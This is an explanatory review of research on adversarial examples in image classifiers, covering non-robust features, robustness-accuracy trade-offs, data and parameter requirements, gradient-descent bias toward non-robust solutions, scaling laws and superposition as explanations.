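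Ilyas and colleagues ran a control that supports this, making the perturbations with a robust network, whose answers rarely change under such small perturbations. After fixed relabelling, the new network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned, for example, to label cats as deer. With perturbations from the standard network, it scored 43.7% on the true labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones.

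Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two initially sceptical researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reproduced the relabelling experiment.

The idea also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same fragile patterns, reversing those patterns fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

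### How wrong labels can teach the right classes

The two-number example shows how this can work. The best linear classifier weights each number by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the first number and 250 for the second. An attack on this classifier spends nearly all of its budget of 0.5 on the second number. An input from the class +1 then has a first number around 1 and a second around −0.4, and it gets the label −1. A new classifier trained on inputs labeled this way gives the first number a weight of −1, which has the wrong sign, and the second a weight of about 1,000. It gives an ordinary input from the class +1 a score of about −1 + 1,000 × 0.1 = 99, so it classifies the input correctly.

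With random labels, the visible content matters even less. If a linear classifier adds up all the training images labelled +1 and subtracts those labelled −1, the visible content mostly cancels out, while the perturbations all add up in the same direction. Suppose a typical image differs from the average image by an ℓ2 length of 14. Averaged over 50,000 images, the leftover content then has a length of about 14/√50,000, or 0.06, compared with 0.5 for the perturbation.

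In this linear case, the new classifier copies the direction that the first one used. Some researchers therefore read the relabelling result as one network learning what another has already learned. In the same discussion, Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another model's training errors, or from its predictions on an unrelated dataset, and do well on the real test set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that this copying is what they have in mind. If the first network's directions were useless on ordinary images, a network that copied them would do badly too.

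*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) disputes that last step. It pictures the images on a thin surface, with the network's boundary close to it, slightly below the cats and slightly above the guacamole. An attack pushes each cat down through the boundary, where it is relabelled guacamole, and each guacamole up, where it is relabelled cat. A new network that separates these relabelled images with another boundary close to the surface also puts the original cats on the cat side. In this account, height above the surface cannot predict the labels of the original photographs, because they all have the same height. The relabelling experiment alone cannot rule out this account, or the possibility that the perturbations exploit overlapping directions inside a crowded network (superposition).

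Unaltered images would provide more direct evidence. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features. Any two imperfect classifiers disagree on some images, so finding such images proves little. The argument depends on the paper's further tests of what causes the errors. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical images.

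The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is broader than the experiments require. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that a useful robust feature added to a useless fragile one meets the definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but argue that such combinations cannot explain their result. The attack would reverse only the useless part, so the new network would link the useful part to the wrong class and fail on the test set.

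### When the data and the attacker measure distance differently

Ilyas and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which a non-robust feature is a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. Each class is Gaussian, with mean μ for y = +1 and −μ for y = −1, and both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The natural distance for the data is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which measures a change δ in standard deviations. The attacker's distance is the ℓ2 norm, which weights every direction equally.

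In the two-number example, a change of 0.1 has the same ℓ2 length in either number, but it is a tenth of a standard deviation in the first and five standard deviations in the second. An attacker can therefore affect the classifier greatly with a small ℓ2 change to the second number.

The model's first theorem calculates the damage. The attacker raises the loss as far as possible but pays a penalty of C times the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation. (The theorem's statement has the plain length, but its proof uses the square.) Here the loss measures how improbable the data are under the learned Gaussians. If σᵢ are the variances in the d directions, the attack adds

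Σᵢ (1 + 1/(Cσᵢ − 1))² − d.

With C = 2 and two directions of variance 1, this is 6. If the variances are 1.4 and 0.6 instead, it is about 36, even though the total is the same. For a given total variance, the damage is smallest when all the variances are equal, because the data's measure of distance then agrees with ℓ2 up to a constant factor.

Adversarial training in this model learns the correct centres but the wrong variances. It replaces each variance σ by σ/2 + 1/λ + √(σ/λ + σ²/4), where 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget. If 1/λ is 0.1, the variance of the first number rises from 1 to about 1.2, and that of the second from 0.0004 to about 0.11. The weights change from 1 and 250 to about 0.84 and 0.94, so the classifier no longer relies almost entirely on the fragile second number, but it also loses most of the benefit of that number's precision. The formula holds for small budgets,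 in a slightly simplified version of the problem that becomes exact as the dimension grows.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In the table above, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to 90.8%. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which such a loss is unavoidable. One feature equals the label y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d further features is weak, with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature barely helps predict y, but if η is 3/√d, the sign of their average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which gives these features exactly the distribution they have in the other class.

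They proved that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p), where δ here is an error rate. For a clean accuracy of 99%, the limit is 19%. On ordinary data, the strong feature contradicts the label on 5% of inputs. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those cases. The attack makes the strong and weak features disagree in the same way on 95% of inputs, but there the weak features are wrong. The classifier still follows them at least four-fifths of the time, so it is right on at most a fifth of these inputs, which is 19% of the total.

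The conflict depends on the norm. Shifting all d weak features by 2η requires a perturbation of ℓ2 length 2η√d, which is 6. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can lower their average only from 3/√d to 2/√d, and its sign is still right about 98% of the time. The same budget can reduce the strong feature from 1 to 0. At this ℓ2 budget there is no conflict, because the average of the weak features is both more accurate and more robust than the strong feature.

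Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, object that real image classes do not overlap as they do in this problem. In CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two training images of different classes is 0.212, almost seven times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. This classifier assigns an image to the class with the closest possible member. A perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r, so an image that starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others never ends up closer to a wrong class.

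This shows that the trade-off is not inevitable on such data, but the condition is easy to meet. Two images are at least 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ if any one of their 3,072 values differs by that much. Constructing the classifier also requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, but the measurements cover only the images in the dataset. Tsipras and colleagues had already accepted that perfect robust classifiers may exist, and argued that networks could still lose accuracy if they currently depend on fragile features.

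The trade-off does appear in trained networks. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang and colleagues, standard training gave 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255, while adversarial training gave 83.5% clean accuracy and 43.5% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network withstood the attack on about 93% of its training images, but much of this robustness did not carry over to new images.

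### What kind of patterns are they?

Non-robust features look like noise but may be small parts of things people recognise. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest the texture of a dog's nose as an example, since it predicts "dog" but is easy to alter. They trained networks on relabelled images, so that the networks could succeed only through non-robust features, and tested them on robustified images, which should contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, a network trained with fixed relabelling should do worse than guessing.

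On nine classes of ImageNet animals, such a network scored 22% to 24% on images robustified with adversarially trained networks, where guessing would give 11%. On CIFAR-10 it scored only 11% to 14%, where guessing would give 10%. The CIFAR-10 result is weak support, and using either result as support means assuming that robustification removes all the fragile patterns. Networks trained on robustified images have low robust accuracy, which suggests that robustification may not remove them all.

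Li and colleagues asked whether the patterns are useful for anything besides learning labels. They took the CIFAR-10 images matched to a standard network, trained other kinds of model on them without labels, and then trained a linear classifier on each model's internal features. They report accuracy as a fraction of the same method's accuracy on ordinary images. With contrastive learning, in which a model learns to recognise two altered copies of the same image, the fraction was 0.43, compared with 0.79 for images matched to a robust network. Other methods included filling in masked patches and removing noise, and the lowest fraction across all the methods was 0.31 for the standard network's images. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same architecture.

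Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. However, they did not test the relabelled images, and Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that the features help in supervised learning, where a model is trained to use any pattern that predicts the labels. Training without labels does little to preserve a faint pattern when the rest of the image shows something else. Li and colleagues' experiment does show that the features are "real" only in a limited sense, since a pattern can predict labels without being much use for describing the image.

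### Adversarial examples without useful features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network without using anything that other networks have learned. His attack pushes the target network towards a wrong class while keeping ten other networks, trained separately on CIFAR-10, on the correct one. He then measured how often these perturbations made a newly trained network choose the same wrong class, and used them to repeat the fixed relabelling experiment.

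| Attack | Fools its target | Fools a new network | Accuracy on true labels after relabelled training | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fool their target almost every time, but they don't transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about the true classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and argues that researchers should treat them separately from attacks on non-robust features.

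Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile pattern to learn. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised the wrong labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so the memorising caused the vulnerability.

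Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that such features are "at least partially" responsible. They add that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between features and transfer, since the perturbations that do not transfer are also the ones from which networks learn nothing. They also argue that networks prefer non-robust features to robust ones, citing their own figures of 43.7% on true labels and 16.2% on shifted ones. Nakkiran's standard ℓ∞ attack gave the opposite order, with 23.7% on true labels and 40.4% on shifted ones, so this preference does not hold for every norm, budget and network.

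The evidence supports the view that useful but fragile features explain some of a network's vulnerability, and rules out the view that they explain all of it. Whether they explain most of it may not have a definite answer, because an attacker can often fool the same network on the same image by exploiting either these features or bugs. Fixing the bugs would leave the fragile features open to attack. But a network that no longer used those features could still be vulnerable, because Nakkiran's attack succeeds on nearly every image without them.

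## Would more data, larger networks or different training remove them?

More data and adversarial training have made image classifiers much more robust, and some theorems suggest that robust networks must also be large, but none of this has removed adversarial examples. All three explanations attribute adversarial examples to learning, which fits the earlier finding that classifiers far more robust than any yet trained are possible on CIFAR-10. A forecast based on hundreds of training runs puts the limit of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 near 90%, and reaching it would take an infeasible amount of computing.

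### Too few examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem in which a classifier needs more training examples to be robust than to be accurate. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise in each of its d entries. The unknown vector θ has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise's standard deviation σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

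Suppose that d = 3,072, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. From one example x with label y, a learner can use y·x as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up 3,072 terms, so the classifier gets about 98% of new inputs right. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. The noise does not cancel in that sum, and it makes the average absolute weight about four times as large as it would be without noise. The attack therefore lowers a typical score of 3,072 by about 3,100, and accuracy falls to about 50%. Averaging y·x over five examples removes enough noise to raise accuracy under the same attack to about 99%.

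If d grows sixteenfold and σ doubles, one example is still enough for clean accuracy, but robustness takes four times as many examples as before. In general, for an ℓ∞ budget ε of up to 1/4, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough, or one example if ε is small enough. No algorithm can succeed with fewer than about ε²√d / log d. The gap grows with √d but can be much smaller than √d. For d = 3,072, √d is about 55, while the learner above needed five examples.

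The lower bound holds for any learner, however much computing power it has. After n examples, the best estimate of θ has entries of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small when n is far below σ². If every entry is below ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. Given the examples, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than chance. The attack does not depend on the classifier, so it works against all of them. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) notes that later work extended the gap from ℓ∞ to other ℓp norms.

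The gap can disappear for other kinds of data. Schmidt and colleagues also considered inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1, where each entry matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to +1 or −1 undoes any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough. On MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, a similar thresholding step greatly reduced the number of training images networks needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

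Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on real images, using subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers). The networks needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under ℓ∞ attack than to reach it without attack. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on nearly all of its training images but on only 47% of test images, a gap that more data should reduce.

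### Too few parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes many parameters. Suppose a function f with p parameters fits n examples of dimension d so closely that its average squared error is below the noise in the labels by a fixed margin. Up to logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is then at least of order

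√(nd/p).

Fitting n labels at all generally takes about n parameters. With p = n, the bound on the function's steepness is √d, or 55 for a 32 by 32 colour image. Inputs in this theorem have a length of about 1, so a function that steep could change its output by 1 when the input moves by 2% of its length. Reducing the bound to a constant takes nd parameters, d times as many.

The theorem assumes that:

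- the labels contain some noise that the inputs do not predict;
- the parameters are not enormous (at most polynomial in n and d), and a small change in them changes the function only slightly;
- the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure in which any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average on nearly all inputs. Mixtures of such distributions also qualify.

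To see where the formula comes from, suppose a fixed function has Lipschitz constant L and the examples have random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, either the inputs where the function is near +1 or those where it is near −1 have a total probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that the function fits all n labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². This bound is nearly the best possible for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, because a sum of smooth bumps, one on each training example, fits the labels with a constant L and n(d + 1) parameters.

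ImageNet has about 14 million images of roughly 200,000 values each, so nd is almost 3 trillion. Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant dimension to be a couple of orders of magnitude smaller, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows. That gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas the networks then trained robustly on ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call this reasoning "highly speculative". The answer depends almost entirely on the dimension, and one estimate they cite, about 40 for ImageNet, would make nd only 560 million, though they doubt that such estimates measure the right quantity.

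Shalizi's objection that a Lipschitz constant need not describe what happens near ordinary photographs applies here too. The theorem also doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the noise, and it is stated for ℓ2, although Bubeck and Sellke expect a version for ℓ∞ to hold.

Later work shows how much the factor of d depends on isoperimetry. For arbitrary bounded data, Wu, Huang and Zhang proved only a lower bound of √(n/p) on the Lipschitz constant, which does not rule out robustness once p reaches n. Peter's *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) allows data with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The original bound still holds if p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. For larger networks the bound can weaken, and in high dimension it then requires only about √d times as many parameters as examples. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) adapts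 the law from regression to classification and also finds that order nd parameters are needed. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer ReLU networks, though the bound becomes weaker by a logarithmic factor, and the limit is still necessary for three layers.

### Robust networks that training misses

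A large enough network may still not become robust, because these theorems don't cover what training finds. Finding a robust network may take too long. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task that has a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm that learns only from averages over the data can find a robust classifier that does meaningfully better than guessing. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), Bubeck, Lee and colleagues proved a stronger version under a standard cryptographic assumption. Both tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that classifying photographs is hard in this way.

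Gradient descent can also fail to find a robust network when one exists, even on an easy task. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with ten clusters of points in 3,072 dimensions. In the setting they analyse, the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, each √3,072 (about 55) from the origin. Every point is a centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each entry. Five clusters are labelled +1 and five are labelled −1.

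A two-layer ReLU network can solve this task with one unit per cluster, each responding only to points near its own centre. An attacker then has to move a point an ℓ2 distance of about 39, halfway to a cluster of the other class, to change the answer. A second network can use just two units, one responding to the sum of the five positive centres and the other to the sum of the five negative ones. It is practically as accurate as the first on ordinary points, but moving a point along all ten centres at once weakens one unit and strengthens the other, so the attacker needs a distance of only about 17.5. For k clusters this distance is √(d/k), so with 100 clusters it would be 5.5, while the first network's would still be 39.

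Ordinary training favours the averaged solution because it needs smaller weights. Once a two-layer ReLU network fits its data, further training with the logistic loss drives it towards a solution that satisfies the conditions for minimising the sum of squared weights while fitting every example by a fixed margin. A single unit that serves five clusters needs less weight than five separate units. In the ten-cluster example, the two-unit network has less than half the squared weight of a ten-unit network, even if those ten units have no bias terms.

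Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved such a result for individual training points that are nearly at right angles to each other. One small ℓ2 perturbation, added or subtracted according to the class, changes the network's answer on all of them. Their main theorem allows at most about d/3 training points. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, replaced the individual points with clusters, which allows far larger training sets and extends the result to test points. Both results hold for networks of any width, so adding units does not help. The same perturbation works on every network that this kind of training can reach, which offers another explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

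Li, Pan and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches the averaged solution in a finite number of steps, but only when d is at least of order k^10. For ten clusters that is 10 billion, so the experiment is better evidence than the proof at realistic sizes. They also found that if the labels name the cluster and not just the class, ordinary gradient descent learns one direction per cluster, and the network's robustness is the best possible up to a constant factor. On CIFAR-10 they merged the ten classes into two groups of five. A network trained on the ten original labels was more robust in ℓ2 at telling the two groups apart than one trained on the two merged labels. Finer labels are not enough for photographs, though, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are trained on all ten classes and still fail under attack.

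Adversarial training can change which patterns a network learns. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, simulated images made of 16 patches. One patch contains a strong pattern of size 2, and the other 15 a weak pattern of size 1. How fast the network learns each pattern early in training depends on the sum of its cubed sizes across patches, which is 8 for the strong pattern and 15 for the weak one. The network therefore learns the weak pattern first, and the loss then falls so low that the network learns little else. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 1.2 can erase the weak pattern but not the strong one, so under adversarial training, progress on the weak pattern stalls and the strong one catches up. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about the 150th pass through the data, then began to rise.

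### How far scaling goes in practice

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured what more data and larger networks add to adversarial training. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For N parameters and D images of ideal quality, their fitted formula is

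loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48.

The loss combines errors on clean and attacked images, and robust accuracy is roughly 1.26 − 0.75 × loss. With unlimited parameters and images, the loss would fall to 0.48, which corresponds to 90% robust accuracy. Halving the two terms that shrink with more parameters and more images would take about 18 times the parameters and 20 times the images, and so over 350 times the computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, also about 90%, would take 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors.

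Their largest training run used a little over 10^21 operations, so this is an extrapolation across nearly nine orders of magnitude. The ceiling also depends on the formula. An alternative that fits their data about as well has a floor of 0.52, which gives a ceiling of 87% under the same conversion.

Within the range they tested, too little data limited robustness more than too few parameters did. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters. With the same amount of computation, they trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images and raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. The law of robustness has little bearing on such networks, because they train on most synthetic images only once or twice and so have little chance to memorise noisy labels.

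Newer work on scale mostly concerns other threats. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but its average covers random noise, masks and image corruptions, not perturbations optimised against each network. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studies language models that classify spam. The computation needed to push attack success below 10% grew roughly as model size to the power 0.6, more slowly than the computation used for pretraining. Adversarial training with a weaker attack did not reach that target at any size. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra computation when the model answers can add robustness if training has prepared the model to use it.

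Bartoldson and colleagues also checked whether people could still recognise the attacked images. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.7% and misclassified 2,629 attacked test images. Three members of the team labelled these images and were right on about 64% on average, while GPT-4 was right on 44%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of these four labellers recognised the original class. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. So an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can change what a small image appears to show, at least when an attacker designs it against a robust network.

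If people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.5%, close to the ceiling in the formula. This match is only weak evidence that invalid images cause the ceiling, because there were just three human labellers, all from the research team, and they also made mistakes on the unaltered versions of these images. Invalid images also don't account for the network's shortfall. Leaving them out raises the network's score to 79.5% and the human score to 96.5%, which is still a gap of 17 points.

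## Do crowded representations or oversized class regions cause them?

Crowded representations can cause adversarial examples in small artificial networks, but nobody has shown how much of the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers they explain. In this account, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so an attacker can activate one feature by slightly changing several others. According to a 2026 proposal, adversarial examples instead exist because each class covers far too much of the space of possible images, which leaves every image close to every class. The proposal's main measurement is partly a measure of the vulnerability it is supposed to explain.

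### Three features in two dimensions

Given an image, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think a layer represents a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in this space. The more strongly the image shows the feature, the further the point lies in that direction. A two-dimensional space has room for only two feature directions at right angles, so a third feature's direction has to overlap with at least one of them. Researchers call this crowding "superposition".

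Suppose the three directions are v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The layer multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds the results to get a point. To recover the strengths, the next layer takes the dot product of this point with each direction and replaces negative values with zero. An image with only the first feature, at strength 1, gives dot products of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. The overlap causes no errors as long as features appear one at a time.

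Suppose an attacker lowers the second and third features from 0 to −0.2. The point moves to −0.2v₂ − 0.2v₃ = (0.2, 0), which is where it would be if the first feature had strength 0.2. The next layer therefore responds as if the image contained the first feature, though it does not. When some features change the measured strength of another in this way, researchers call the effect interference.

The attacker gains most by changing all three features at once. An ℓ∞ budget of s lets each feature change by up to s, so raising the first and lowering the other two by s increases the first feature's measured strength by 2s. With an ℓ2 budget of s, the largest increase is √1.5·s, or about 1.22s. If the features didn't overlap, the largest increase would be s under either budget. More crowding makes the attack stronger. For 100 directions of length 1 spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the largest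 increase is √(100/20)·s, or about 2.2s, with the ℓ2 budget and can be as much as 21s with the ℓ∞ budget.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) linked superposition to adversarial examples. Superposition is useful when features are sparse (absent from most inputs), because overlapping features then rarely appear together. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out that compressed sensing, the mathematics behind superposition, guarantees accurate recovery only for random inputs, so the guarantee does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

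### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied superposition across 30 networks by changing the share of inputs that contained each feature, from 100% down to 10%. Networks trained on sparser features packed more of them into the 20 units. They measured vulnerability as the reconstruction error after a one-step ℓ2 attack with a budget of 10% of the average input's length.

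Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. When Gorton and Lewis repeated the 2022 experiment with its original attack, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. With their own attack, vulnerability dipped for networks that stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and they could not explain the dip. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of superposition. They argue that this should make the networks with sparse features look less vulnerable than they are, because fewer ReLU units are then active to pass on a perturbation.

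They also tested the reverse effect, of adversarial training on superposition. The training reduced the number of features per hidden unit at a given sparsity, and in the pair of networks they examined closely, it halved the average overlap between features. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as their number.

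Nobody knows all the features in a real image classifier, so researchers can't count them or set their number. For a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis therefore used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder as a proxy for superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. They reasoned that its error should be higher when the layer contains more superposition. They compared an ordinary ResNet18 with versions trained against ℓ2 attacks with budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With 8, 16 or 32 active directions per reconstruction, the error was consistently lower for more robust networks.

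Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns, so its activations may vary in fewer ways. An autoencoder would then reconstruct them more accurately even if no features overlapped. This is a plausible alternative to superposition as an explanation, although Gorton and Lewis say they cannot think of one. Their experiment also tests only how changing robustness affects the substitute measure, so it can't show that superposition makes a real network vulnerable.

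In another test, they counted the autoencoder's active features on attacked images. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step gradient attack that stays within the budget, raised the count in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. The one-step fast gradient sign attack barely changed it. An attack that works through interference should activate many features, as PGD did. But the autoencoder was trained on ordinary images, so it might need more features to reconstruct unfamiliar activations of any kind.

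### Predicting the perturbation

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could calculate the best attack. Each input contains one or more numbers for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions, fewer than k, and then computes one score per class. Because they knew the rule for the correct class, they could check that a perturbation had fooled the network without changing which class was correct.

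Let W be the matrix that compresses the input and w_c the weights that turn the compressed input into the score for class c. A perturbation δ raises the score of class b relative to class a by (w_b − w_a)·Wδ. For a given ℓ2 length this is largest when

δ is proportional to Wᵀ(w_b − w_a).

Each input number therefore changes according to how much its class's direction overlaps with the difference between the two competing classes. Perturbations found by PGD closely matched the predicted ones. The average cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

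The match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because the formula is the gradient of the score difference and PGD follows gradients. The two should therefore agree in any linear network, crowded or not. Varying the crowding is more informative. With as many dimensions as classes, the team found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. The table gives robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 for several amounts of crowding.

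| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Both crowding and the number of classes increase along each row, and more classes may be harder for any network to tell apart. But the number of classes can't explain the whole pattern, because robust accuracy was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions.

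### Why attacks would transfer

Superposition may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The most effective perturbation depends only on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the same perturbation is most effective against both. Two networks are therefore vulnerable to the same perturbations if training leads them to arrange the features in the same way.

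Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the data determine how similar these arrangements are across networks. Features that often appear together tend to get directions that interfere little with each other. When the input numbers were independent, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes appeared in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

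For photographs, the similarity may depend on how the networks were trained. The team found that image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 arranged the ten classes in similar ways, such as placing "cat" close to "dog". When they started from a network trained on millions of other images, the order of the classes varied randomly between runs. That network made almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10, so they suggest that the shared arrangement comes from classes that networks tend to confuse. If so, attacks that exploit interference between class directions should transfer less well between highly accurate networks.

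### Attacks on image classifiers

To run tests on real images, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer of m dimensions just before the class scores of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. They asked whether overlap between the class directions predicts how an attack changes the scores of all classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car might also raise the score for "ship" and lower the score for "horse". For each attack, they correlated the predicted and actual changes in these other scores. The results are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

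| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with predicted side effects | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Overlap predicts the side effects well when the layer is narrow. This is partly because, in two dimensions, an attack that moves an image from one class towards another has little freedom in how it affects the other classes. The same pattern appeared without a narrow layer when large weights were penalised more heavily. The activations then varied mainly in 6 directions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

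The last column is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. Widening the layer cut the overlap to a fifth but raised robust accuracy by only about two percentage points. Among images that the network classified correctly, the share that withstood the attack fell from 20% to 15%. Accuracy under blur, noise and similar damage, by contrast, rose from 50.2% to 77.2%. Stevinson and colleagues use this difference to argue that narrow layers don't cause vulnerability simply by reducing the network's capacity. From these figures, crowding among the class directions also seems to affect the form of an attack more than its success. Crowding in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, could still matter.

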